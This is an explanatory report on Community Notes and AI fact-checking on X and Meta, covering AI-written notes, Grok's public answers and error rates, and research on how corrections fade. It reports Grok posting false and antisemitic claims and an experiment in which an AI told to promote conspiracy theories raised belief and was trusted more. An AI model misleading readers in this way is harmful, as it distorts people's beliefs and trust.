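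A bigger uncertainty is whether the comparison posts were similar enough to the posts that displayed notes. Contributors had proposed notes on the comparison posts too, but raters had not accepted them, perhaps because the posts were less clearly false or more divisive. Matching posts on their earlier popularity doesn't remove that difference. The data also predate AI-written notes, which tend to appear sooner.

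### Why an earlier study found no effect

*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that introducing Community Notes had reduced engagement with misleading posts. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news* (Renault, Restrepo Amariles and Troussel, 2024) found that displaying a note on a post cut later reposts by almost half and made the person who posted it 80% more likely to delete it.

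These results are compatible. The roll-out study tested whether misleading posts in general drew less engagement once the system existed, and a note can do little to reduce engagement if it appears after most of the reposting is over. Renault and colleagues looked at what happened after a note appeared. Both teams warned that notes might be too slow.

Members of the two teams then worked together on a larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024). They analysed 237,677 posts with notes and the more than 431 million reposts that followed. They found that displaying a note reduced further spread by 62.0% on average and raised the odds of deletion by 103.4%. But they concluded that notes might come too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

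The version published in *Nature Communications* reports a 61.2% fall in later spread and a 14.9% fall in total engagement across the system, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). This gap resembles the one Slaughter and colleagues found using different methods. The effect was weaker for political posts and posts by high-profile accounts.

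A study in *Information Systems Research* compared X posts whose notes were public with posts whose notes had stayed private, visible only to contributors. Authors were 32% more likely to delete the posts with public notes, as beSpacific's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports. This is one of the few direct comparisons of public and private correction, but it measured whether authors deleted posts, not what onlookers believed. Being corrected doesn't seem to make authors more careful in future, judging by *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

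### Less sharing does not show a change in belief

Reposts and likes measure behaviour, so a 46% fall in reposts doesn't mean that 46% of readers changed their minds. People may stop sharing a post for reasons that have little to do with belief. Someone may still think the claim is true but not want to be seen spreading a post with a correction under it. Another person may have doubted the claim all along and shared it only to mock it.

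A note's effect on belief matters more than its effect on reach, because most of the people it could help see the false post and its correction together. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, a note prevented about 166,000 views of an average post, but about six times as many views occurred while the note was displayed. None of these studies measured what those viewers believed afterwards. The experiments with replies suggest a small improvement on average, but a displayed note differs from a stranger's reply because it sits directly under the post and has passed a vote. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues in which people trusted fact-checks that explained a post's context more than generic warnings. Trust may make a correction more persuasive, but it is not a measure of belief in the claim.

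### How many false posts get a note, and how soon

In October 2026 NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined posts on X that spread false claims about the coming midterm elections. It reported that 93.1% displayed no note. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), an article in The Straits Times from the news agency AFP, reports that 13 posts did display one. If those 13 made up the remaining 6.9%, the sample contained about 188 posts. The unflagged posts included four false claims that NewsGuard attributed to Elon Musk, X's owner. X did not respond to AFP's request for comment.

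NewsGuard built its sample around 27 false claims. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of them went unflagged, so the 13 notes seem to have been on posts spreading the other four. Because NewsGuard chose the claims, its figure doesn't measure the share of all false posts on X that lack a note. Claims about election fraud are also a hard case for an algorithm that requires agreement across political camps.

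EconoTimes points out that AFP didn't give the sample's size, its dates, or the method of calculation. The dates matter because a post without a note on one day may have one on the next. The press reports also don't make clear whether contributors had written notes that failed or had written none, and more writers would help only in the second case.

In an earlier study, done before the 2024 US election, the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate, or CCDH (2024), found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation were never shown to users. The study covered 283 misleading posts, of which 209 displayed no note, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Crowd-Sourced Fact Checks on X Failing*. Where a note appeared, the post had 13 times as many views as the note, so people saw the note in only about 8% of views, compared with roughly 37% in Slaughter and colleagues' broader sample.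 The difference may come partly from the subject, because notes on contested claims need longer to win support from both sides.

Figures from Miller and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many posts on X get a note. In four weeks of June 2026, X's own AI note writer, the Community Writer, had notes displayed on about 3,600 posts. These made up 52% of all displayed notes, so the total was around 7,000, or 250 a day. In the same period, about 683,000 posts entered the largest pool that X offers to AI writers, which includes posts that users have questioned even informally. At most about 1% of the posts in this pool ended up with a displayed note. Many of them were surely accurate, since a single user asking Grok "is this true?" can be enough to put a post in the pool.

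Delay has been a problem from early on. Bloomberg analysed 400 false posts from the first two weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and found that a note typically took seven hours to appear. ProPublica and the Tow Center found a median of just over five hours in the first week of November, after X improved the system. Some notes appeared almost at once because the post reused an image or video that X had already matched to a note. This matching could help with a fake picture that many people repost, but not with chatbot answers that repeat a mistake in different words.

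AI writers have shortened part of the delay. In the largest pool where AI writers find posts, the median post was about three hours old when it arrived, and a tenth arrived within nine minutes of being posted. In the smallest pool, which contains the posts with the most requests for a note, the median age was about ten hours. These times cover only the wait before an AI writer can find a post, and human raters still have to vote on any note it writes.

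Grok's answers usually have small audiences, so a note on one may never collect ten ratings. The Community Writer is also designed to skip posts that too few people see.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that propose notes. Contributors see a program's notes only after it passes a test, in which X checks its 50 most recent notes for working links, abusive language and opinion presented as fact. After that, the number of notes it may submit each day depends on its hit rate. X calculates this rate by subtracting the notes rated not helpful from those rated helpful and dividing by the total number of notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows 500.

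By June 2026 the Community Writer alone accounted for 41% of proposed notes, 52% of displayed notes and 55% of the views of displayed notes. It is supposed to follow the same rules as outside programs. It first predicts which posts are likely to earn a displayed note. Two versions of xAI's model Grok then search the web and X and either draft a note or skip the post. Other models discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to accept. One of them compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources, so a note that calls a video old has to link to the same video. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

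Miller and colleagues work on the Community Writer at SpaceXAI, so they are assessing their own product. They report that it is fast and makes good use of raters' time. When it and someone else both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings, and 29% of those ratings went to notes that were eventually displayed, compared with 17% for top human writers.

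They also describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, because 42% of posts with a displayed note had no human proposal, while 30% had no AI proposal. But this is uncertain, given their other figures. The number of notes displayed per day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer's share was still 52% by then, all other writers together had about a tenth fewer notes displayed than before AI writers arrived. Some human contributors may have stopped writing because an AI note was already there. Miller and colleagues interpret that as approval of the AI note, but people may also have lost interest in writing.

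Li and Bakker, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was needed and to write it. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The table's percentages for raters' reasons cover posts that had both AI and human notes.

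| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful overall | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Favourable ratings that praised the sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Critical ratings that called it argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Critical ratings that called it incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

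The lower display rate doesn't show that the AI notes were worse. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of notes, 66% of the human notes came first and had more time to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18), and the difference in display rates was no longer statistically significant. Raters of all political leanings also tended to prefer the AI notes, although the advantage was smallest among raters on the right.

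Raters' main complaint about the AI notes was that they weren't needed. The program often took jokes, satire and personal opinions literally and corrected them as factual claims. Raters who criticised AI notes were about as likely to call them incorrect as raters who criticised human notes, so the AI's politer language and better sources did not come with a clear reduction in perceived errors. The AI notes were also longer and harder to read, which may limit their effect, since Slaughter and colleagues found larger drops in engagement with posts whose notes used simpler language. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where detecting a fake often requires specialised tools.

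Human raters make the final decision on an AI's note. X labels such notes as AI-generated on the rating form and on the note's detail page, so an onlooker who reads only the text under the post may not know that an AI wrote it. The raters are volunteers and don't have to open the cited sources. The models that screen the drafts are not a fully independent check, because X trained several of them on past ratings to predict what contributors will accept.

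This arrangement has a particular weakness when the false statement came from an AI, because the Community Writer drafts its notes with Grok and might repeat a mistake from one of Grok's public answers or fail to flag it. No one appears to have tested how often this happens, but Full Fact found that the same fake could fool models from several companies. People can also introduce Grok's errors into notes. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes cited a Grok page as a source, compared with 0.4% of the AI notes. Grok also uses Community Notes as evidence when it answers questions, so a mistake could pass back and forth between them and look better supported each time.

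X is also testing Collaborative Notes, which AI and human contributors write together. The AI drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the AI revises it. People can therefore correct a note before the public sees it, whereas a rater who finds a mistake in an ordinary note can only vote it down or write another. Miller and colleagues left Collaborative Notes out of their analysis, so the 52% share doesn't include them. The *AI Community Notes tracker* from Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, follows the share of notes written by AI alone or by AI and people together.

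### Meta's and TikTok's versions

Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta has published far less data than X. In March 2026 its Oversight Board said that Meta had promised data "on par" with X's, but that in November its public page still linked to only about 40 recent notes at a time.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, found a fuller data feed behind that page and collected 6,519 notes displayed in the month before the midterm elections. Meta told him that it displays an average of 240 notes a day, which is close to the estimate for X above. An AI model classified about a quarter of the notes he collected as concerning US politics, and he agreed with its classifications in 90% of the cases he checked. Some notes corrected politicians, whom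 Meta's professional fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks.

Mantzarlis's study describes what the notes contain but can't show whether they reduced sharing or changed beliefs. Outside researchers also lack the data on ratings and rejected notes that they would need to repeat Slaughter and colleagues' analysis on Meta's platforms. Meta nevertheless began testing its notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America in September 2026, as a step towards replacing professional fact-checking there. The Straits Times reports that the Oversight Board considers notes an inadequate replacement. TikTok has a similar system called Footnotes, but no independent study of its effects appears to have been published.

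## Are the public answers of AI assistants corrected where people can see it?

Grok's answers are posts on X, so users can reply to them and contributors can write Community Notes on them, but visible corrections of its mistakes appear to be rare. In spring 2025, at least half of its answers received no reply. Grok always answers in a reply, and the notes X displays are almost never on replies. X also doesn't display notes confirming that a post is true, which leaves few ways to correct Grok when it wrongly calls a post false.

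### Who reads Grok's answers

In the sample that Bobek and colleagues took between March and May 2025, the median request to Grok came 5.18 hours into the thread, and Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to answer. Wack and Warren, who looked only at requests to check a post, found a median wait of 59 seconds in early 2026. Grok can make mistakes both when it checks claims and when it answers other questions. About 18% of the requests in the 2025 sample asked whether a claim was true, and 37% asked for other information, such as where a surname comes from.

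The median Grok answer received 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. An impression is counted each time a post appears on somebody's screen, so the 44 may include the person who asked and people who scrolled past. Grok's answer appears beneath the request, which is usually a reply itself, so most people who see the original post probably never see the answer. During the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport was viewed more than 6.8 million times on X. According to DFRLab, the uploader insisted that the video was real and tagged Grok in the replies, where Grok contradicted him. Viewers had to open the replies to see Grok's answer.

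These small audiences add up. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant that answers on X. Their latest count, cited by Wack and Warren, is 1,555,275 requests between February and September 2025. If the answers to those requests also had a median of 44 impressions, at least half had 44 or more, for a total of at least 34 million impressions. But the onlookers were spread across a huge number of threads, so correcting any one answer would have reached very few of them.

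### How often the answers are wrong

Nobody has published an overall error rate for Grok's public answers. The closest estimate comes from a September 2026 version of Renault, Mosleh and Rand's paper, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*. For that version, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Wack and Warren report that verdicts from Grok-3, the model behind the answers, matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

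On this sample, Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with each other, so it was not necessarily wrong about the other 42% of posts. A verdict of "uncertain" from one side and "false" from the other also counted as a disagreement. An earlier version of the paper, based on 100 posts, found a clearer gap, with 54.5% agreement for Grok and 64.0% among the fact-checkers. The newer figures supersede these, but they still describe an old model.

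In the earlier version, Renault and colleagues found that when Grok and Perplexity both assessed a post, one called it true and the other false in 13.6% of cases. If both were judging the same claim, at least one of them was wrong each time, so at least 13.6% of the posts they both assessed received a wrong verdict.

Grok also gives conflicting verdicts on the same post. Wack and Warren collected true or false verdicts from Grok on 19,042 posts, and their figures imply that 233 of these posts received both. At most 4,530 of the posts had more than one verdict, so the verdicts conflicted on at least 5% of the posts where a conflict was possible. An onlooker who read only one of the answers would not know about the other.

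As a further check, Wack and Warren used a Perplexity model to assess 600 of the posts independently. Where it reached a conclusion, its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates overstate Grok's accuracy if both models tend to make the same mistakes. Readers often can't check Grok's answers themselves, because only 30.4% of them named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

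Accuracy also varies with the subject. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) advises against relying on Grok during breaking news, citing its false claims about American strikes on Iran, the killing of Alex Pretti and the attack at Bondi Beach. He adds that research suggests Grok's verdicts may be right more often than wrong across large numbers of posts, and may improve over time.

Tests of other chatbots have also had mixed results. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had already assessed. Web search improved the models' results only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were online. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports better results from a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. Popular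 chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse.

An assistant's behaviour can also change from one week to the next. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok in its published instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. An accuracy figure from one period may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers onlookers read a few months later.

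### What right and wrong verdicts do to readers

AI verdicts influence readers whether or not the verdicts are correct. In a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, Renault and colleagues found that seeing AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, readers can always see which assistant has answered, so a correct verdict from Grok may help some onlookers more than others.

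An older experiment shows how wrong verdicts can cancel out the benefit. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them false. One group saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5, now several generations old, under every headline. These participants hadn't asked for the verdicts, much like an onlooker who finds one of Grok's answers in a thread. Other groups saw fact-checks written by people, or none.

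ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. Of the true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Belief in the four true headlines that it called false fell by 12.75 percentage points. Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because readers took its uncertainty to mean that they might be true. Both results depend on very few headlines.

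DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment as the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.06 percentage points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT's verdicts lowered it by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance. An assistant that identifies nearly every false headline can still fail to improve discernment if it seldom recognises true ones.

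Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people still follow the mistakes that remain. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 705 Americans, using chatbots built on GPT-5.1 with web search. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale before and after asking a chatbot about each one. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the experiment, the chatbot's political slant and whether the headlines were true. The table shows the average change in trust.

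| Headline and verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when a chatbot correctly confirmed one. Wrongly endorsing a false headline had a smaller effect. Some of the change may not have been due to the verdicts, because the headlines the chatbots got wrong may have differed from the others in ways that also affected trust, and because everyone rated the headlines twice. The chatbots' political slant made little difference, except that confirming a true headline had a weaker effect when participants disliked what it implied and saw the chatbot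 as politically distant. By contrast, the response to Grok, whose name and owner are already politically charged, was partisan.

Correction may undo the damage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When researchers instructed the AI to promote the theory, belief in it rose substantially, and a later correction reversed the increase. But the people the AI had misled rated it as more informative, and trusted AI more, than people for whom it had debunked a theory. People misled this way have little reason to look for a correction, so it would have to reach them unprompted.

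Participants in the GPT-5.1 and conspiracy experiments talked to the AI themselves, whereas onlookers read an answer to somebody else's question and may pay it less attention. No study appears to have compared the two groups. DeVerna and colleagues' older experiment comes closest to the onlooker's situation, but it placed a verdict under every headline, where it was much harder to miss than a reply deep in a thread.

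### Notes under the posts that Grok is asked about

A note displayed under the original post can contradict Grok's answer without mentioning it, and it can reach far more people than the answer. Such notes are uncommon, and they usually appear after Grok has answered. Bobek and colleagues identified 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about in spring 2025. Contributors had written notes on 4.9% of them, and raters accepted 18.8% of those notes. Displayed notes appeared a median of 21 hours after the post, and in 85.7% of these cases users had already asked Grok about the post.

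Wack and Warren also found in 2026 that notes usually appeared after someone had asked Grok about a post. They began with 47,899 requests from January and February, a 10% random sample of those containing phrases such as "is this true". Excluding deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies left 29,294 posts that started a thread. Only 3.3% of these carried a displayed note seven months later. Grok had given about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. Half of the displayed notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, and only 5.7% appeared before it.

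Some of the notes contradicted Grok. Of the 9,785 posts that Grok had judged true, 152 displayed a total of 171 notes. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify these notes, and it labeled 98 as asserting that the post's central claim was false. Most of the others objected to a post's framing, added missing context or made some other point without disputing the central claim. At most about 1% of the posts that Grok had endorsed therefore displayed a note rejecting its verdict, and Grok may have been right in some of those cases.

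Asking Grok about a post doesn't seem to bring it to contributors' attention. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were not significantly more likely to get a displayed note, after accounting for popularity and other differences between posts. Since then, X has begun using such requests to choose posts for its AI note writers, so the connection may now be stronger.

Grok may also have drawn people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's introduction to project participation in Community Notes without it. In the following three months, note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Other changes on X at the time could have contributed to the decline. If Grok did cause it, the assistant reduced the number of people who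 might have corrected its mistakes.

### Notes on Grok's own answers

A note attached to Grok's answer would be the most direct public correction, because everyone who later opened the answer would see it. Wack and Warren's data suggest that this almost never happens. They found one displayed note among 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check, a rate of about 0.02%, compared with 3.3% for top-level posts. One case is too few for a precise estimate, but even if the true rate were five times higher, displayed notes would still be more than thirty times rarer on replies than on top-level posts.

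Grok didn't write those replies, so the rate for its own answers may differ. Someone expressed doubt about each of the 5,384 replies, sincerely or not, whereas at least half of Grok's answers receive no reply, which suggests an even lower rate for Grok. But contributors may take a special interest in a well-known chatbot's mistakes, and a notorious answer can get far more than 44 impressions. The Tehran thread, where X's head of product pointed Grok to a note, was an exception of this kind.

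The small audience makes a note unlikely in any case. A note needs ten ratings, and only registered contributors can rate. If all ten came from viewers of a typical answer, nearly a quarter of its 44 impressions would have to produce a rating. This isn't a strict limit, because contributors can also find notes without first seeing the post.

Researchers could replace this inference with a count by matching notes to Grok's posts, since X publishes data on every note and Grok answers from a single account. They could then see how many of those notes X displayed and how long each took to appear. No one appears to have published such a count.

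### When Grok calls a true post false

If Grok wrongly endorses a false post, contributors can still put a note under the post itself. They can't do the same for a true post that Grok has wrongly rejected, because X lets only other contributors see notes that vouch for a post.

Wack and Warren traced this restriction to X's public scoring code. Both rules that can get a note displayed exclude confirming notes, which vouch for a post, but the rules for rejecting notes still apply to them. Raters can therefore get a confirming note rejected but not displayed. X stopped giving confirming notes any status in March 2022, after raters had often said that the posts didn't need a note. It later resumed rating them but did not restore the status that allows display. X says in its documentation that it plans to do so.

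Contributors keep writing these notes anyway. They wrote 2,981 on 1,557 of the sample's top-level posts, and 60.6% of the ratings on these notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading.

Of the confirming notes, 1,037 contradicted Grok by supporting posts it had judged false, and 62.2% of the ratings on these notes were "helpful". These ratings don't prove that the contributors were right, because people who like a post may write notes defending it and rate each other's notes highly. The percentage also comes from raw ratings, which the bridging algorithm hasn't adjusted for partisanship.

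Perplexity's ratings give another rough indication of how many true posts Grok labels false. Of the posts Grok judged false that Perplexity could assess, Perplexity rated 20% as accurate. If that rate held for all 9,257 posts that Grok judged false, about 1,900 of them would have been true, and none of those could display a note saying so.

The bar therefore applies to the type of mistake that had the larger effect on trust in He, Horne and Nevo's experiments. The remaining public remedies all depend on somebody reading further down the thread. A user can reply to Grok, Grok can retract its answer, or a contributor can write a note classifying the answer itself as misleading. The rules allow such a note, but it has the same low odds as any note on a reply.

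Allowing confirming notes would put the correction under the original post, where far more people could see it. These notes could also mislead readers when a post is literally accurate but gives a false impression. Wack and Warren recommend testing whether displaying confirmations improves belief in true claims without making people more confident in such misleading posts.

### Who corrected Grok in two public disputes

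In June 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted photographs on X of National Guard troops deployed to Los Angeles sleeping on floors. The photographs were genuine, but Grok cast doubt on them when users asked, and screenshots of its answers spread. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* counted 434 replies to Newsom's post that tagged Grok. In nearly 68% of them, users asked about the photographs, for example whether they were authentic.

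Many people asked Grok, so its doubts appeared in many separate answers and couldn't be corrected in one place. A user who challenged one answer would have reached people reading that exchange, but not those who had read another answer or a screenshot. A confirming note under Newsom's post could have reached more of them, but the rule prevented X from displaying one. PolitiFact checked the AI answers and published its findings on its own site, so onlookers would see them only if they visited the site or followed a link.

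The other dispute, from the same month, shows that a public correction by a chatbot's owner isn't necessarily reliable. After a shooting in the United States, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. In a public reply to the chatbot, Elon Musk called the answer a "major fail" and "objectively false", and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". Xataka On's *'Major Fail'* presents his reply as a response to an answer he didn't like. Readers of the thread saw Musk contradict his own company's chatbot, and his position gave his reply an authority that didn't depend on the evidence.

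There is little systematic evidence on how quickly people correct Grok or what happens to its false answers afterwards, and individual cases vary widely. Grok repeated its mistake about the Tehran video after several people had corrected it, and its false reply about the Glasgow fire later disappeared. State officials said in 2024 that Grok had repeated false election information for ten days before a correction (Fortune, 2024). In the dispute over political violence, Musk ended his reply to Grok with "Working on it", promising a change to the model as well as to the answer.

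## How long does a correction last?

After someone corrects an AI's false answer, a reader may still believe the answer, or may accept the correction but gradually return to the false belief. The answer may also stay on the page, where new readers can find it. Each of these can happen without the others.

Most people believe a false claim less after a correction, but the claim often still influences their reasoning somewhat, and the drop in belief can fade within weeks. No published experiment appears to have followed onlookers over time after they saw an AI's mistake corrected. The evidence comes from studies of invented news reports, human misinformation and conversations in which an AI did the correcting, so applying it to those onlookers is an inference.

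### The warehouse fire

The best-known demonstration of the continued influence effect is a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. American students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire that might have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in the closet, and later read that the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the students who had read the false detail used it more often to explain the fire.

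The difference was large, with the two groups' averages about one and a half standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 1.52). *I know It's false* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions about the fire, participants divided ten points among four possible answers. Those who had read the false detail gave it an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, compared with 15.8 in the control group. Spreading the points evenly would have given it 15. The effect (d = 0.69) was less than half the size of the original, and the small sample makes this estimate imprecise.

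An earlier paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), shows that the false detail matters because it explains something. In an experiment with 61 students, those who read about the flammable materials and then saw the correction made an average of 3.40 inferences based on the materials, such as blaming them for the toxic fumes. Students who never saw the correction made 3.88. A third group read that the same materials were in a shop across the street and made only 1.13, although 80% of them could recall what the shop sold.

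When asked directly what had caused the fire, only 13% of all the students named the materials. Direct questions can therefore miss much of a false claim's influence. Most of the experiments on onlookers relied on direct questions about a post's accuracy, so they may have missed people who rejected the claim when asked but still used it in their reasoning.

A second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether a correction works better when it supplies another cause. Some students learned only that the closet had been empty. Others also learned that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson.

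| What students read | Inferences based on the flammable materials | Direct mentions of the materials |
|---|---|---|
| The false claim, without a correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| The false claim, then a denial | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| The false claim, then a denial and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson, without the false claim | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The denial alone made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it could recall it. Adding evidence of arson reduced inferences from the false claim by more than a third, but students given that evidence still mentioned the materials about as often as the others who had read about them. In the Tehran thread, a reply saying only that the video did not show Los Angeles would have left readers wondering what it did show. A reply that also identified the boulevard and the strikes would have told them.

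### Why a false claim keeps its influence

One explanation is that people combine what they read into a mental account of an event. A correction that removes the cause leaves a gap, so they keep using the false cause until they have another to replace it. Another explanation is that people remember both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. Both could happen at once.

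In an experiment reported in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) gave 435 people a report about a waterworks that had shut down after many fish died. One source blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and another later retracted the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned which it was just before they read each statement, and others only afterwards.

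When participants knew about the sources in advance, an accusation from a journalist had more lasting influence than one from a blogger, and a retraction from a journalist reduced that influence more. Learning about the sources late made no difference, even though participants knew about them by the time they answered. This suggests that the effect does not depend entirely on what people recall when they make a judgement.

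Hey and colleagues had also asked participants how they understood the event immediately after the retraction. These answers fully accounted for the effect of the accuser's credibility and partly for that of the person who retracted the accusation. This supports the idea that people don't fully update their mental account of an event, although the experiment also produced some effects that this idea can't explain.

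Readers on X can see that an answer comes from Grok as they read it, so their trust in Grok may affect how firmly they accept the answer. A general reminder later that Grok makes mistakes might then do little to change their minds. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that even when people were warned in detail about the continued influence effect beforehand, they still relied on retracted information to some extent, though less than they did without the warning.

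False claims about people may be easier to undo. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed evidence on whether a retracted allegation still affects how people see the accused person. The evidence may be mixed because an allegation keeps its influence only when it fits what else people have read about that person. If so, a chatbot's false accusation might do more lasting damage when it matches the person's existing reputation.

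### How large the effects are

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give different answers partly because some measure how far a correction reduces belief in a false claim, while others measure how much influence the claim still has afterward.

Walter and Murphy's *How to unring the bell* (2018) took the first approach and found a moderate average effect. Walter and Tukachinsky's *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020) took the second, combining 32 studies with 6,527 participants, and found that misinformation still had a small influence after correction. Chan and Albarracin's *Reply to* (2025), a response to critics of their earlier meta-analysis, gives an average correction effect of 0.39 for false claims about science. The table converts results reported as correlations (r) to approximate values of d, assuming groups of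 equal size.

| Meta-analysis | What it measured | Reported result | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter and Murphy, all misinformation | Effect of the correction | r = 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Walter and Murphy, invented for an experiment | Effect of the correction | r = 0.48 | 1.09 |
| Walter and Murphy, from the real world | Effect of the correction | r = 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Chan and Albarracin, science | Effect of the correction | d = 0.39 | 0.39 |
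| Walter and Tukachinsky | Influence left after the correction | r = −0.05 | −0.10 |

Corrections had much less effect on real misinformation than on invented claims, perhaps because people often already have opinions about real issues. An AI's mistakes could resemble either kind. For example, few readers already have an opinion about where a video of a burning street was filmed, but many have one about which side commits more political violence.

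On average, the corrected claims in Walter and Tukachinsky's analysis kept far less influence than the one in the original warehouse experiment. That average covers many kinds of claims and corrections, so some claims may keep much more influence than others. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when people had seen the false claim several times or when the correction came later. The delay before a Community Note appears may therefore weaken its effect on people who saw the post earlier and come back to it.

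The figure for science is disputed. Chan and Albarracin's original meta-analysis reported that attempts to debunk false claims about science were on average unsuccessful, with a pooled effect of 0.11 in the corrected version. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objects that this figure combines two opposite measures, counting belief people gave up as positive and belief they kept as negative, so the two largely cancel out. He compares this to averaging the weight a dieter lost with the weight the dieter failed to lose and concluding that the diet did nothing.

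When Simmons separated the measures, he found average effects of 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence. His correction effect is larger than Chan and Albarracin's because he used a different statistical model. Chan and Albarracin reply that they never claimed corrections had no effect, and that they pooled the measures because only 28% of the experiments reported both. They also found signs that researchers leave experiments with ineffective corrections unpublished, so 0.39 may be too high. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the experiments differ so much. Both sides agree that corrections reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them.

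### What happens after days or weeks

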